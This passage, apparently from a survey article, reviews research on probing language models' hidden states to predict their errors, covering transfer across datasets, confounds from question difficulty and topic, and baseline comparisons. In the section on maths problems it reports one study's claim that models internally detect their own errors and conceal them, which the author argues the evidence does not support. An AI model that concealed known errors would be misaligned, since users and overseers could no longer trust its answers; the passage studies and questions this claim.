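Trivia covers many topics, which may be why a probe trained on it transfers well. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on narrower sets of questions, using the hidden state just before the answer in one model, Gemma-3-4B. They used nine medical sets and five reading-comprehension sets, training each probe on one set and testing it on another of the same kind. Average AUROC fell from 0.624 on the probe's own set to 0.558 on other medical sets, and from 0.759 to 0.709 on other reading sets.

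They then trained on all the sets in a group except the one used for testing:

| Training data | Activations used | Medical | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other set | all 2,560 | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other sets | all 2,560 | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| All other sets | 250 chosen at random | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| All other sets | 250 chosen by the best rule | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| All other sets, training stopped early | all 2,560 | 0.691 | 0.795 |
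| The test set's own training questions | all 2,560 | 0.637 | 0.759 |

Training on several sets recovered all of the loss. Part of the benefit may come from the amount of data rather than its variety, since eight medical sets contain about eight times as many examples as one.

The rows with 250 activations show how easily a selection rule can get credit for a gain that random selection nearly matches. The best rule for the medical sets kept activations that separated right from wrong answers about equally strongly in every training set. It raised the AUROC by 0.062, but choosing activations at random raised it by 0.050, and the difference is within the statistical uncertainty. The rule also ignored the direction of the separation. Only 11% of the activations it kept had the same direction in all eight training sets. Many of the others tended to be higher for errors in one set and lower for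 errors in another.

Probes also scored higher on the medical questions, at 0.669, with a method designed to make a probe work equally well on every training set, but the same training procedure with that part switched off reached 0.691. The gain may instead come from stopping training early, which limits how closely the probe fits its examples, much as using fewer activations does. With 2,560 weights, a probe can learn the topics and writing style of its training questions instead of signs of error. For every probe on the full hidden state, the penalty selected for large weights was the strongest that Jafar and colleagues tried, so a still stronger one might have given the same gain more simply.

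None of this helped probes transfer between the two kinds of task. Probes trained on medical questions had an average AUROC of 0.500 on reading questions, and those trained on reading questions had 0.489 on medical ones, no better than guessing.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the language model. Kazei trained probes on one set of factual questions and tested them on another, using three sets in all, and measured their advantage over always giving the more common label. The probes kept 81% of that advantage with Llama 3.2 3B, but it collapsed with Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

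A linear probe may also miss some of the information that transfers to new datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained small non-linear probes on trivia and tested them on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe still transferred when it used only the 256 main directions of the hidden state. With fewer directions, transfer dropped sharply, and with 16 it disappeared.

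### Hard questions and failing answers

Even a probe that transfers may detect only how hard a question is. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and a test has 50 of each. The model gets 60 questions right, 45 of them easy, and 40 wrong, 35 of them hard. A score of 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one then has an AUROC of 0.81, although it uses no information about the particular answers.

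A difficulty score is easy to build from a language model's hidden states. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), a linear probe predicted human difficulty ratings for competition maths problems with a rank correlation of up to 0.88.

Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted Qwen2.5-3B's errors on 200 new maths problems with an AUROC of 0.953 after the model had written its full solution. Predictions based on agreement among five solutions scored 0.823, and those based on the model's stated confidence scored 0.674. After only the first step of the reasoning, a probe reached 0.787, while a classifier based on the words in that step reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect their own errors and conceal them.

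The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The text classifier saw only the first step, but the hidden state after that step also depends on the question, so the question's difficulty alone could explain the gap.

To check whether the probe was just tracking problem difficulty, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems. On problems where Qwen2.5-3B got some solutions right and some wrong, the probe's average estimate of error was 0.28 for the right ones and 0.48 for the wrong ones. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.45 and 0.50. With a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, the difference wasn't significant, though only 14 problems had mixed results.

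Another of their experiments is more revealing. They sampled 12 solutions to each problem and let the probe pick the one it rated least likely to be wrong:

| How to pick one of 12 solutions | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Any right solution counts | 88% | 91% |

Yuan and colleagues present this as evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reveals errors but can't be used to fix them. But picking a finished solution requires only a score that separates right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem, not a change to the model's reasoning. Their score separated them poorly, and much of the 0.953 probably comes from separating hard problems from easy ones.

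Their attempts to change the reasoning itself also helped little. Removing the error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. *ChainSearch* (2026) likewise found that a probe could predict correctness from hidden states during a search task, but that shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction didn't consistently improve the model's answers. This doesn't matter for predicting errors, which only requires judging whether an answer is correct.

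### Forty-eight tokens into a logic problem

Kirin's study examines most carefully what a probe may be detecting. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The probe combines hidden states from three layers on all four loops. Each question contains a few facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

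In earlier versions of the study, the probe used the hidden states just before the line containing the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting whether it would be wrong. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens and excludes answers in which a program found a conclusion stated that early.

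On 412 such answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, measured by the average and lowest log-probability of the 48 tokens. Token confidence is a weak baseline because the model often begins by restating the facts, and it can assign high probability to those words whether or not it will solve the problem.

Kirin then tried stronger baselines. A classifier based on the words of the question and the 48 tokens reached 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text, reached 0.770, about the same as the probe, but its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by its first stated conclusion rather than its last. A baseline using only the number of reasoning steps the question needs and the length of the prompt reached 0.686.

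A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested difficulty properly, with an analysis fixed in advance:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states look very informative when the baseline is token confidence alone. When the baseline also includes facts about the question, they add 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). These facts include which option is correct, which would be unknown for a new question, so the comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage.

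Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Across 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token confidence and the question's features. So on these logic questions, the probe detects something beyond difficulty.

The signal the probe detected seems to be related to haste. In 78% of all the pairs, including those used for training, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. The signal was also not unique to the hidden states, since the word-based classifier ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school maths problems and 57% on a related model. Neither result is clearly different from chance.

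### What hidden states add to the output

A comparison with token confidence can show only that hidden states contain more information than that one number. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) use a much stronger baseline, a predictor trained on the question, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then add a score from the hidden states and measure how much the AUROC rises.

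In one task, a model has to recall the identifier of a computer security weakness or attack technique. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, the model answers multiple-choice questions about computer security.

| Task and model | Output and question | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
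| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Hidden states predicted errors best on the identifiers, but they added least there because the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. That score is probably so high because the same invented identifiers appeared in both the training and the test answers, so a predictor could memorise them. Results on this task therefore provide little evidence about open questions in general.

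The multiple-choice gains are more meaningful, but they shrink as the baseline improves. Llama often explains its choice, and the first baseline left out the explanation. Including the explanation reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and repeated answers made the hidden states' contribution look larger but made the combined predictor worse, so a large gain can be a sign of a poor baseline. Similarly, in image classifiers, MSP already contains most of the useful information in a feature distance.

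*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) adds each possible answer to a multiple-choice question and scores it using a direction in the model's hidden states, learned from 50 examples. On a set of science questions, picking the answer with the highest score beat picking the one with the most probable wording by 10 to 32 percentage points on five models. The paper concludes that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses, but this conclusion depends on the comparison with the most probable wording, which is a weak baseline.

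But the probability of an answer's wording is a poor measure of the model's choice. A common phrase can be more probable than a rare technical term even when the technical term is right, and the model scores each option without the others in its input. A stronger baseline would list the options with letters and use the probabilities of the letters. Li and colleagues included those probabilities in their baseline, and hidden states then improved the predictions only modestly.

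The direction also didn't help with answers that a model had written itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the direction to pick one. The picks were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the answer the model gives by always choosing the most probable next token. At least one of the five was right for 46.7% of the questions, so better picks were possible. They attribute the result to a difference in format, since the direction came from short, tidy answers and the model's own were longer and more varied.

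Li and colleagues' modest gains are compatible with Kirin's large gain over token confidence. Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning, the output may contain little about the final answer, so hidden states can easily outperform token confidence. When a model chooses between lettered options, though, its output probabilities already reflect the choice. Kirin also found that once several complete answers were available, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about whether to abstain. Hidden states seem most useful before a system has generated a full answer.

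On some tasks, hidden states seem to contain more information than the model's text. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did. The linear model had an advantage because the examples also taught it what typical values look like. But it could do better than the text even when the labels came from other statistics, which suggests that this advantage does not explain the whole difference.

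### Telling knowledge of an error from difficulty or topic

A question's topic, like its difficulty, can make a probe's results misleading. Kazei points out that many tests mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can predict most errors on such a test by detecting mentions of 2025. Kazei therefore added obscure questions whose answers were probably in the training data, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of them wrong.

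Kazei also compared each probe with the best of four predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty. With Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states raised the accuracy of predicting right answers by at most 3 percentage points, within the variation between test runs. With Llama 3.2 3B, they raised it by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions.

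Size doesn't explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model gave almost the same margin as the small one. One possible cause is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, which might make the limits of its knowledge easier to read from its hidden states. Kazei's baselines don't use the model's output, so the result shows that Llama's hidden states help predict wrong answers better than the question alone, but not that they add information beyond Llama's token probabilities.

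The best evidence that a probe detects mistakes would come from comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe would have to rank them correctly more often than both a strong reader of the same text and a baseline that includes the token probabilities, even on new kinds of questions. Kirin's probe passed part of this test on one kind of logic question, but the text readers did about as well on the second set.

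This test doesn't work for a probe that uses only the question, because the probe gives the same score whatever the answer is. Such a probe can be tested by comparing models instead. If one model has learned a fact and another hasn't, a probe trained on the first should predict the first model's errors better than the second's. If it predicts both equally well, it has probably learned which questions are hard for models in general, as Han and Zhang's mentors seem to have done with images.

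A score that tracks difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain. But a classifier that reads only the question might produce such a score with less computation, and the score would miss mistakes on easy questions, which are the ones people least expect.
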